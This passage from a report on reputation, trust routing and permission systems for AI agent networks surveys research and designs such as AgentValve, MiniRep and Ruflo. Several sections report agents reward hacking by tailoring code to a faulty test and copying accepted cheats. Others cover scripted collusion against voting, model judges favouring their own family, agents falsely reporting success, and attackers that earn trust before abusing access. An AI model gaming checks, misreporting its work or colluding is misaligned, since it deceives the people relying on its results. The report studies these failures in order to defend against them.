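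Suppose the payments company trusts Elm, a software firm, with $100, and Elm trusts Birch with $80. The company pays Birch $50 for a small audit. The contract transfers the money at once and reserves $50 of capacity on each link, so no other payment can rely on the same trust. The company's feedback then determines what happens to the reserved capacity.

| | Company to Elm | Elm to Birch | Company to Birch |
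|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $100 | $80 | none |
| Free capacity while awaiting feedback | $50 | $30 | none |
| After positive feedback | $100 | $80 | $50 |
| After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline | $100 | $80 | none |
| After negative feedback | $50 | $30 | none |

Positive feedback releases the reserved capacity and creates a direct link, so the company can make its next payment to Birch without Elm. Negative feedback permanently destroys the reserved capacity, reduces what Birch can take from others through Elm, and lowers the company's trust in Elm, which vouched for Birch. The system is not a form of insurance, because the company doesn't get its $50 back.

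A malicious buyer could misuse negative feedback to destroy capacity that honest nodes need. AgentValve makes the buyer pay first. An attacker's ordinary routes must start with a link to an honest node, which the attacker can get only by paying an honest node and giving positive feedback. The link's capacity equals the payment, and later false negative feedback uses up that capacity along with the capacity of the links beyond it.

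A limit on route length then caps the damage at a multiple of what the attacker pays honest nodes. If a route can have at most H links, and one of them must be the attacker's own, each dollar paid to honest nodes can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest nodes. With a limit of six links, $10 of purchases could destroy up to $50 of capacity. The attacker also receives the goods it bought. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a refund would return the attacker's money and leave the capacity in place, so the attack could cost much less than the price of the purchases.

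### Tests and costs

Zhang and colleagues built a test network from transfers between owners of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum between 29 January and 2 August 2026. It had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links with a median capacity of about $12. They attached up to 10,000 fake identities to each of five parts of the network. The amount at risk stayed constant under AgentValve, but grew in proportion to the number of fakes under two simpler rules, based on the number of good ratings or the value of reported sales. The test confirms that the software keeps to the limit, but the comparison was bound to favour AgentValve because the simpler rules had no limit.

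They also simulated malicious buyers on this network. The damage was greatest with a limit of eight links, when buyers destroyed an average of $3.60 of capacity for each dollar they paid, compared with a theoretical maximum of $7. In an artificial network designed for the worst case, the damage reached that maximum.

In the real network, only 1.8% of ordered pairs of owners had any route between them. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 of these connected pairs and tried to send payments of up to about $12. With at most six links per route and four routes per payment, 41 payments succeeded. With at most ten links and eight routes, 50 did. In 44 cases, the links were too small for any setting to work. These figures are optimistic because Zhang and colleagues treated every past transfer as a purchase that had satisfied the buyer.

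The network was also fragile. Removing the most important link cut off 12% of the pairs that had been connected, so a malicious buyer who chose targets well could do more harm than the dollar figures indicate. Denser networks should work better. On an artificial network of 8,192 nodes with six outgoing links each, 85% of payments succeeded with a limit of six links, and all succeeded with a limit of eight.

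A payment over a direct link costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, about three times the cost of an ordinary token transfer. Direct links might be common, since 87% of the transfers in the data were repeat payments between the same two owners. A payment along a single route of eight links would cost about 11 to 56 cents at the same prices, and feedback adds 1 to 7 cents. The average x402 payment that Jin and colleagues counted was 5.5 cents, so the protection could easily cost more than the purchase. A blockchain with lower fees would make small payments more practical.

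### What the limit leaves out

The limit covers what honest nodes can lose at one moment, and it can rise. Suppose an attacker enters the market with $100 of capacity from a trust root and does honest $100 jobs for ten buyers. Each satisfied buyer creates a direct link worth $100, so with the original $100 the attacker can now take up to $1,100 at once. Each buyer has some evidence for its trust, but an attacker can earn that trust on purpose, as some did in EigenTrust's simulations.

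Total losses can be larger still if buyers don't notice the fraud. When the deadline passes without feedback, AgentValve releases the reserved capacity as though the result had been neutral. If Birch delivers a worthless audit and the company takes a year to discover this, Birch could meanwhile use the same $80 link to cheat other buyers many times. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A longer deadline would give buyers more time but would tie up capacity for longer. It would also help a malicious buyer block honest buyers by repeatedly reserving capacity and letting the deadline pass.

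For many tasks, the payment is the smallest part of the risk. The company pays Birch $50 and gives it the source code of a payment system. If Birch sells the code or misses a serious flaw, the loss could be thousands of times the price, and AgentValve's limit wouldn't reduce it. The company could ask for a route large enough to cover the possible damage, but somebody would have to estimate the amount, and links with a median capacity of $12 wouldn't carry that much.

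The guarantee also assumes that the trust roots are honest, because a dishonest root could give an attacker unearned capacity. Like EigenTrust's designers, Zhang and colleagues don't say how to choose the roots. They also don't explain how to replace a bad one.

A new seller can buy capacity from a trust root while the root's budget lasts, but it pays a non-refundable dollar for each dollar of capacity. This stops an attacker from getting free starting capacity by registering more identities. Cedar would also have to pay $500 before it could accept a $500 job from a stranger, or else start with much smaller jobs. New buyers don't pay this fee, because they can make a first purchase from any seller that has a large enough link from a root.

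### Deposits and repeated work

A deposit like AgentBond's costs an honest newcomer much less than an entry fee of the same size, because an honest seller gets the deposit back. If Cedar could earn 5% a year on its money elsewhere, a $1,000 deposit would cost it $50 a year, while a $1,000 entry fee would cost it the full $1,000. Someone who invents identities can't avoid this cost, as long as each identity has to lock up its own money and can't pledge the same deposit for several jobs at once.

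However, somebody has to decide whether the seller misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick saw this as the main advantage of entry fees, which need no judge. The judge also has to catch enough of the fraud. A deposit deters cheating only if:

deposit × chance of losing it ≥ gain from cheating

If stolen code is worth $5,000 and the judge would catch one thief in four, the deposit has to be at least $20,000 to deter theft. Few newcomers could afford that for a small audit. If the forfeited deposit goes to the client, as it does in AgentBond, the client also has a reason to make false complaints. If several reviewers decide by majority vote, a single party could pose as most of them.

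A client can reduce the need for a judge by giving the same job to several nodes and comparing their results. Using two nodes doubles the price, and a majority vote needs at least three. The nodes must also be independent, which is the problem Douceur set out to study. If an attacker adds 80 fake identities to a pool of 20 honest nodes and the client picks three nodes at random, the attacker will control at least two of them in about 90% of draws. The client therefore needs some other protection against fake identities before it can rely on a majority vote.

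A client that can do the work itself could repeat only a sample of the jobs and require a deposit from the seller. Checking one job in twenty adds about 5% to the cost if the client's own work costs the same as the seller's. But the chance of catching any one bad job is at most 5%, so the deposit has to be at least 20 times what the seller could gain by cheating on that job.

Giving the same task to several agents and comparing their results works best when correct results are identical, as they are for many calculations. Two competent auditors may find different flaws in the same code, so a difference between their reports doesn't prove that either cheated. Comparing the reports also wouldn't reveal whether an auditor had kept a copy of the code, and each extra auditor is another party that could keep one.

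## How do genuine nodes fail together?

Nodes with real, separate owners can still fail together, because many run the same language model and different models often make the same mistakes. Suppose the payments company buys three audits instead of one, and Alder, Birch and Cedar all report that a login routine is safe. If all three use the same model, the two extra audits add little evidence. A filter for fake identities wouldn't help, since every identity is real. Genuine nodes can also copy one another's cheating, collude, or give higher marks to work that resembles their own.

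### How many faulty nodes a network can survive

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked how a group can agree on a plan when some members are Byzantine, meaning that they may do anything, including telling different members different things. If messages are unsigned, the other members can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the group. A network therefore needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to survive f arbitrary faults.

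Three nodes can't reliably agree if one of them is faulty. Suppose A has to tell B and C whether to suspend an auditor, and B and C then tell each other what A said. B hears "suspend" from A, but C tells B that A said "keep". B can't tell whether C is lying or A sent two different orders, because it receives the same messages in both cases. With a fourth node, B would have three accounts of A's order and could follow the majority.

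Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because C can't misreport a signed order. But that result assumes messages arrive within a known time. On the internet, a node can't tell a dead node from a slow one, and the limit applies again. A node can wait for only n − f replies, since f nodes may never answer. Up to f of those replies may be false, which leaves at least n − 2f honest ones. The honest replies must outnumber the false ones, so n must exceed 3f.

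The formula depends only on how many nodes are faulty, not on why they failed. Seven nodes can tolerate two faults. If five of them run the same model, and some pattern in the code makes that model approve anything, one flaw produces five faults and the guarantee no longer holds. To ensure that a flaw in any one model causes at most two faults, the seven nodes would need at least four different models, with none running on more than two nodes.

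Engineers have tried a similar remedy with ordinary software. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a review of a 1999 design by Castro and Liskov, describes N-version programming, in which developers write the same program in several different ways so that a bug affects no more than a third of the copies. According to the review, this is difficult and doesn't always work, because developers tend to make similar mistakes.

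The classical guarantee also covers only agreement, not correctness. Seven auditors that misread the code in the same way can follow the protocol perfectly and agree on the wrong answer.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose five auditors each judge correctly, 80% of the time, whether a piece of code is safe. If they err independently, the chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

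If five nodes are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to 94%. If all five err on the same cases, accuracy stays at 80%, even though the client has paid for five answers.

An intermediate scenario is more realistic. Suppose one case in ten fools every auditor, and the auditors err independently on the rest. Each auditor is still right 80% of the time overall.

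| How the auditors err | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right | Unanimous verdict of 5 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 94% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Together on a tenth of cases | 89% | 90% | 17% |
| Always together | 80% | 80% | 20% |

In the middle row, five auditors get most of the possible benefit, and another 96 add one percentage point. The last column matters more to a buyer who sees only the verdicts. A unanimous verdict is almost certainly right if the auditors are independent, but wrong about one time in six if they share a few traps.

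### How far models' errors coincide

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another set of questions, most with ten options, the study compared 349 models. When two of those were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

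Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. Upgrading every node in a federation could therefore make each node more accurate but their errors less independent.

Shared errors can also shut out newcomers. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit. But if buyers' nodes share a misconception about what a good auditor's profile looks like, Cedar could lose every job because of it.

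Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven companies answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli then calculated:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation (φ) of 0.391, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

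The questions may exaggerate how often the models make the same errors. Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree and took the majority view of 100 people as correct, so models that shared a defensible minority reading would count as sharing an error. However, the nine judges were worth only 2.0 independent votes even on a test of choosing the better of two answers. The panel was right 92.7% of the time on that test, compared with 95.5% for the best judge alone.

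Two obvious remedies did little. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. Kohli also weighted each vote by the judge's measured accuracy, much as a federation might weight votes by trust scores, but this only raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weighting can reduce a bad judge's influence, but it can't produce a verdict that no judge gave.

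*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models it examined, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No vote or router that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2% of problems, so testing nodes two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

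The majority often rejects a right answer that at least one model in the pool gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a reliability benchmark from 2026, reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A router that picks the right model for each question might do better, but Chen tried four routers on a mixed set of questions and none reliably beat sending every question to the best model.

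For two checkers, a formula shows why diversity has limited value. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two nodes each have an error rate of 20%. Reducing the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both err from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a similar pattern in 15 open models. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second measurement method, joint acceptance rose slightly. Both methods used probes, which are small classifiers that read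 a model's internal activity, so the figures for written answers may differ.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect shared errors without an answer key. The client asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If two models accept both, they have certainly made a shared error. The check misses shared errors when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. For written answers, it caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

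### MiniRep: a cap on what one model can contribute

If copies of a model aren't independent, a voting rule can count each copy as less than one vote. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a rule for groups of agents that all answer the same question, and tested it against seven threats.

| Threat | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | Submit the same randomly chosen wrong answer |
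| Optimised coordinated | Search for the wrong answer most likely to change the result |
| Diverse collusion | Submit different proposals that support the same wrong conclusion |
| On-off | Build a reputation, then attack on every task |
| Adaptive | Build a reputation, then let only some members attack at a time |
| Arithmetic | Change one operation in an honest answer |
| Boundary value | Change one limit or constant in an honest answer |

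MiniRep first gives each answer a quality score between 0 and 1. The score depends on agreement with the other answers, with each model counted once, and on the opinion of a small language model trained to spot wrong answers. Another small network looks for signs of manipulation, which feed into a risk score. MiniRep then adjusts the weight that the agent has earned from its past record:

current weight = past weight × e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

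An answer with no risk and a quality 0.2 above the median gets 1.8 times its agent's usual weight. An answer with a risk of 0.9 gets less than a thousandth of the usual weight, and further penalties apply if MiniRep blocks it. An agent therefore can't rely on a good record to get a suspicious answer accepted, whereas the saboteurs in DART could until the removal rule excluded them.

The cap comes next. If m agents run the same model, their combined weight can't exceed:

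weight of the heaviest member × (1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1))

Under the cap, three equal copies count as at most 1.11 votes and five as at most 1.19. In the earlier example with seven nodes, the five copies would win a plain vote 5 to 2. With the cap, they would lose 2 to 1.19 if the other two nodes agreed with each other. The cap helps when the five share a flaw, but it produces the wrong answer when they are right and the other two are wrong.

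The tests used ten agents, three of them malicious, and 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and labelling emotions in text. The next table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods in each case. Those methods included plain voting, the beta model and EigenTrust.

| Test | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
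| Mathematics | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| Emotions, exact match | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Emotions, partial credit | 36.4% | 34.4% | 34.9% | 33.9% |

MiniRep's clear advantage is in mathematics, and it is just as large without an attack. This suggests that MiniRep was better at picking good answers, rather than unusually resistant to bad ones. The attacks lowered its mathematics score by 4.8 points and the beta model's by only 0.9, though the beta model started from a lower score. MiniRep also had its small language model's output before choosing an answer, while the rivals received that output only afterwards. The experiments never switched off the cap alone, so they don't show how much it contributed.

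MiniRep also requires data on which agents share a model. A company that runs all the agents has this data, but A2A doesn't reveal a node's model. An operator with five copies of one model would gain influence by registering them under five model names. Even with accurate labels, the cap would treat Claude and Gemini as independent, although Kohli found their errors more closely correlated than those of two models from OpenAI.

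### Collusion among a minority

Colluders don't always need a majority to distort a vote. In the programming test, an equal vote scored 79.5% without an attack and 51.8% on average when three of the ten agents were malicious. This is probably because the selection rule favours programs with the same structure as others in the pool. Honest programmers can solve a problem in many ways, so their programs seldom match, while colluders can become the largest group by submitting identical ones. Security audits have the same weakness, because competent auditors may list different flaws while colluders submit identical lists.

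Zhang, Liu and colleagues scripted these attacks, and the EigenTrust and Cairn simulations also used scripted attacks. The results therefore measure how much damage collusion could do, but not how often agents with separate owners would collude unprompted. Colluding agents can also submit exactly the same votes as agents that share a flaw. A buyer can discount both groups' votes in the same way, but should punish only the colluders.

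### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Nodes that start out independent can become alike by reading one another's work. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

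Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass the faulty test.

In Vaid's experiments, only 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

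In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would lead to more cheating both in the record and afterwards. But when Vaid planted the cheats in a controlled experiment, the effect was also large.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated after one accepted cheat |
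|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every Claude model or task, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

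Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives later agents both permission and a method. A rejection removes the permission, but the working code stays in the record.

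Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it started to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest teammate warned agents in the team chat, 20% cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%.

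The habit did not always carry over to a new problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so other kinds of cheating may spread more or less easily.

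### What if the raters have seen the cheat?

Vaid's agents wrote code and did not score one another for reputation, so any conclusion about raters is an inference. In some systems, such as DRF, the agents that do the work also rate each other's work. If auditors learn from published reports that a long list of trivial flaws earns a rating of 95, some might start padding their own reports. They might also come to see padding as normal and reward it when they rate other auditors. The high rating would then act like the "accepted" label in Vaid's experiments, and each new vote would reinforce it.

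No one would have faked an identity or agreed to collude, so a search for common funders would find nothing. Weighting votes by trust could make the problem worse, because the auditors that gained the most from padding would also have the most influence.

Vaid's reviewer is evidence against this chain of events. It ran GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that readily copied cheats, yet it rejected all but one cheat. An agent may therefore reject cheats by other agents that it would commit itself. But the reviewer only reviewed, so it had no cheat of its own to excuse. None of the 17 experiments tested this directly by showing agents an accepted cheat, letting them work, and then asking them to rate a similar cheat.

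A federation could take some precautions without waiting for that test. Raters could vote before seeing other votes, as in Johnson's system. The federation could also label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. Deleting rejected work from the record might help too, though Vaid lists this as a question for future research.

### Models that judge their own kind

Raters can unintentionally favour nodes that resemble them. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for marking other models. The judge gave too much credit to less accurate models, particularly those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It gave too little credit to more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

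Suppose a rater scores other nodes by comparing their answers with its own, and is right 80% of the time. A node running the same model gives the same answers, so it scores 100%. A better node is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the rater's. It and the rater are both right on 76% of questions and both wrong on 1%, where they may give the same wrong answer, so the better node scores at most 77%. A router that trusted these scores would send the work to the node running the rater's model. A rater that reads the reasoning behind an answer might do better than one that only compares answers, if it can follow the argument.

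Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, is harder to measure than it looks. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. More careful studies compare the judge's opinion of an answer with another evaluator's opinion of the same answer.

With that control, the bias is common but uneven. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, compared judges with human raters and six unrelated control judges, and found excess preference for related models in most pairings. But *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports effects of only a few points. Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points,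 and Alibaba's Qwen marked its own family down by 2.8.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. This is weak evidence on its own, since a fair coin would land heads at least nine times in 12 tosses about 7% of the time.

In the medical study, hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. Ten models judged sets of story requirements chosen from a common list, so the sets carried no trace of any model's writing style. With names hidden, self-preference disappeared. When the researchers added labels, judges raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered those of sets labelled as another model's, even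 when the labels were false. Names and style can therefore each cause bias, and hiding the names on medical answers leaves their style in place.

Familiar style may not fully explain self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs that were equally predictable to the judges. On a scale where 1 means no bias, self-preference was still 1.48 for programming, but only 1.03 for health questions. It also grew with answer length, perhaps because long answers are harder to check.

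A federation could ignore votes from raters that run the same model as the node they rate, if operators declare their models honestly. This would exclude the twin in the example, but different models would still share some errors. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's bias towards each model on questions with known answers, and correcting for it. The payments company could do this by planting known flaws in sample code and asking each rater to mark the resulting audits. But it can only plant flaws that somebody already knows about, so the correction would not account for a type of flaw that no model or person has noticed.

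## What happens when reputation decides what a node may do?

A trust score can also determine which files a node can read, which tools it can run and how much it can spend once it has a job. Mistakes in granting these permissions are harder to undo than a bad choice of supplier. The payments company can replace an auditor that writes a poor report, but if it gives a dishonest auditor access to its customer database, the auditor can copy the data and keep it even if the company cuts off access the next day.

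Permission rules also require more from a reputation score than routing does. A router only ranks candidates, so it still works if every score is too high by the same amount. A permission rule compares each score with a fixed threshold, so a given score must always indicate the same level of trustworthiness. EigenTrust scores would be a poor basis for such a rule because they shrink as nodes join.

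### Ruflo: one average for everything

Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, is an open-source add-on for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Its README, the introductory page of the code repository, describes a federation feature that lets agents on different machines or in different organisations exchange work. A remote agent proves its identity with cryptographic keys and starts out untrusted. At that level it can see what the federation offers but not the other side's stored memory. The software then keeps updating a score:

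trust = 0.4 × success + 0.2 × uptime + 0.2 × threat + 0.2 × integrity

The software gives an agent more privileges as it builds a good history and downgrades it instantly if it misbehaves, with "no human in the loop required". The trust level also affects whether the software blocks personal data in outgoing messages, redacts it, replaces it with a scrambled code or passes it on unchanged.

The README doesn't define the four terms or give the score for each level. Success is presumably the share of tasks completed. Threat must measure the absence of danger, or a dangerous node would earn a higher score. Integrity is the most ambiguous, because it could mean that a node behaves honestly or only that its messages arrive unaltered.

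If each term runs from 0 to 1, a node with full marks for success, uptime and threat but zero for integrity scores 0.8. An honest node that fails half its tasks but has full marks on the other terms gets the same score. A gain of 0.1 in success offsets a loss of 0.2 in integrity.

Other ways of combining the terms would prevent this trade. A weighted geometric mean raises each term to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so the total is zero if any term is zero. A cap is stricter, because the total can never exceed the integrity term. The next table compares these methods for a node with full marks on every term except integrity.

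| Integrity | Ruflo's average | Geometric mean | Average capped at integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean hardly differs from the average until integrity is very low. The cap responds at once, but one false accusation can take away an honest node's access, so the integrity term needs to come from a reliable source.

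What a node with a score of 0.8 may do depends on the thresholds. Brainwires, an open-source library that also ties an agent's capabilities to its score, sets the thresholds at 0.9 for high trust, 0.7 for medium and 0.4 for low. A node with no integrity but a score of 0.8 would rank as medium there, a level meant for agents with a good track record.

A single offence barely changes a slow-moving average, so an "instant" downgrade probably needs a separate rule that overrides the average. Ruflo may have such a rule, but the README doesn't list the offences that would trigger it.

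It also doesn't explain who decides that a task succeeded, although success makes up 40% of the score. *CRITICAL* (2025), an issue in the project's tracker from August, describes a fault that let agents report false successes without consequences. If the federation score still relied on such reports, a node could earn 0.4 for work it never did.

### How much of Ruflo works

Two reviews of Ruflo in the spring of 2026 produced very different counts of genuine tools. In April, *Ruflo / Claude-Flow Audit* (roman-rr, 2026) found that only about 10 of more than 300 tools worked as advertised. The function meant to check signatures on votes accepted every signature, and the "Byzantine" voting took place inside a single program. A month later, the project's own review classed about 195 of 240 tools as real, according to AlphaSignal's *How Ruflo Turns Claude Code Into a Multi-Agent Platform With Memory*.

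Repairs may explain part of the difference, and the reviewers may have had different standards. The project's review still conceded that the command for starting an agent only wrote a record, and that the voting system could not communicate between machines.

Neither review tested the federation feature's trust score. PolicyLayer's *federation_trust*, an entry in a registry of agent tools, lists a command for viewing a node's score, which is some evidence that the software exposes one. Before relying on the score, an operator would still have to check where each term in it comes from and which privileges each level grants.

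### AgentReputation: a separate record for each kind of work

Ruflo's formula has one success term for all tasks, so a long record of easy work could earn an agent access to difficult work. *AgentReputation* proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. A card records how often the agent succeeded, how recently, and how strong the checks were. Static analysis, which scans code without running it, ranks below automated tests, which rank below review by an expert who tries to break the work.

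A component called the policy engine uses the relevant card to decide which agent gets the job, how much data and which tools it can use, and how thoroughly to check its work. A breach of integrity directly lowers the score and leads to closer checks on later jobs.

The paper illustrates this with a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One candidate has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, which automated tests confirmed. The other is a newcomer that has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate. Experts reviewed each audit by hand.

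A single overall score would probably favour the debugger, but the policy engine uses only the security cards. The debugger's security card covers just ten tasks, which only automated scanners had checked. The engine therefore either rejects the debugger or requires a large forfeitable deposit from it, and gives the newcomer the job on standard terms. The debugger can still build a proper security record by taking less critical security jobs under expert review.

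Separate cards alone would not guarantee this result. If the debugger passed all ten scans and the engine scored each card with the beta model from earlier, the debugger would get (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.92. The newcomer's success rate amounts to 25.5 good audits out of 30, so it would get (25.5 + 1)/(30 + 2), or 0.83, and the debugger would still win.

The newcomer wins under this formula only if each scan counts for less than about 0.38 of an expert review. *AgentReputation* ranks the types of check but doesn't assign them weights, and it lists how to measure their strength as an open problem. Somebody would therefore have to choose how much a scan counts, and that choice would determine whether the newcomer wins.

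The proposal includes no experiments, and its example is constructed so that the newcomer is the right choice. The example shows why a combined score can mislead, but not how often separate cards would lead to better decisions. An auditor that fails 15% of expert reviews may also be a poor choice as the only safeguard for $10 million, even if it is the best candidate available.

### AGTP-TRUST: a limit that no score can raise

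Neither Ruflo's README nor *AgentReputation* limits how much access a good record can earn. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST) sets a limit based on verified identity (Hood, 2026). The specification is part of a proposed protocol for communication between agents. It is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The task force has not endorsed it. The October version keeps the tiers and scoring scale of the June version.

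| Tier | Evidence of identity | Most that the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, verified | Control of a web domain, an entry in a public log, or control of both a domain and a blockchain address | Anything the protocol allows, including payments and delegation |
| 2, asserted | The operator names an organisation but offers no proof | Read-only queries, unless the agent has a separate cryptographic certificate |
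| 3, experimental | None | Development and testing only |

The trust score is a separate number from 0 to 1. A verified agent with a poor history might score 0.30, while an asserted agent with a good history might score 0.85. The asserted agent still can't make payments without a certificate. Hood leaves the receiving side to decide how scores affect permissions, so it can restrict the verified agent further because of its low score.

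Hood also warns against simple averages, which let a high value on one measure make up for a low value on another. Hood recommends that weak evidence of an agent's origin or of the software it actually ran should lower the whole score. Ruflo's formula has no such rule for integrity.

The limit protects against unknown parties more than against bad ones. Controlling a domain doesn't show that its owner is competent or honest, and an attacker can register one too. Verification does give an injured party a place to start looking for the operator.

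An agent's server may state the agent's tier with every response, and Hood lets other nodes act on that statement without checking the agent's signed identity document. This could weaken the limit in practice, because a node that skips the check relies on the agent's server to report the tier truthfully.

The draft also recommends maximum ages for scores, from 24 hours for a read-only query down to 30 seconds for a purchase. But it only advises score issuers to update the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes. On a five-minute schedule, a score would be fresh enough for a purchase only 10% of the time. A score calculated ten seconds ago may also be based on evidence from last year.

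Votes from other nodes have no defined role yet. Hood reserves a place for "peer reputation" as one part of the score but leaves the method for later. The method for calculating an agent's behavioural history is also unfinished.

### Earning trust in order to spend it

All three designs rely on a node's past conduct to predict its future conduct. This is reasonable when a node's faults occur at random, as with a careless auditor, but it fails when a node behaves well until it can gain from misbehaving.

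Suppose 85% of the nodes in a federation are honest and never fail, 10% are careless and fail one job in five, and 5% are patient attackers that do perfect work until they get valuable access. The payments company considers only nodes with 20 clean jobs on record.

| Kind of node | Share of all nodes | Share of nodes with 20 clean jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 85% | 94.3% |
| Careless | 10% | 0.1% |
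| Patient attacker | 5% | 5.5% |

The requirement removes nearly all the careless nodes, but the attackers' share of the remaining nodes rises slightly. Asking for 200 clean jobs would make the attack slower and more expensive, but it wouldn't distinguish patient attackers from honest nodes, because their records are identical.

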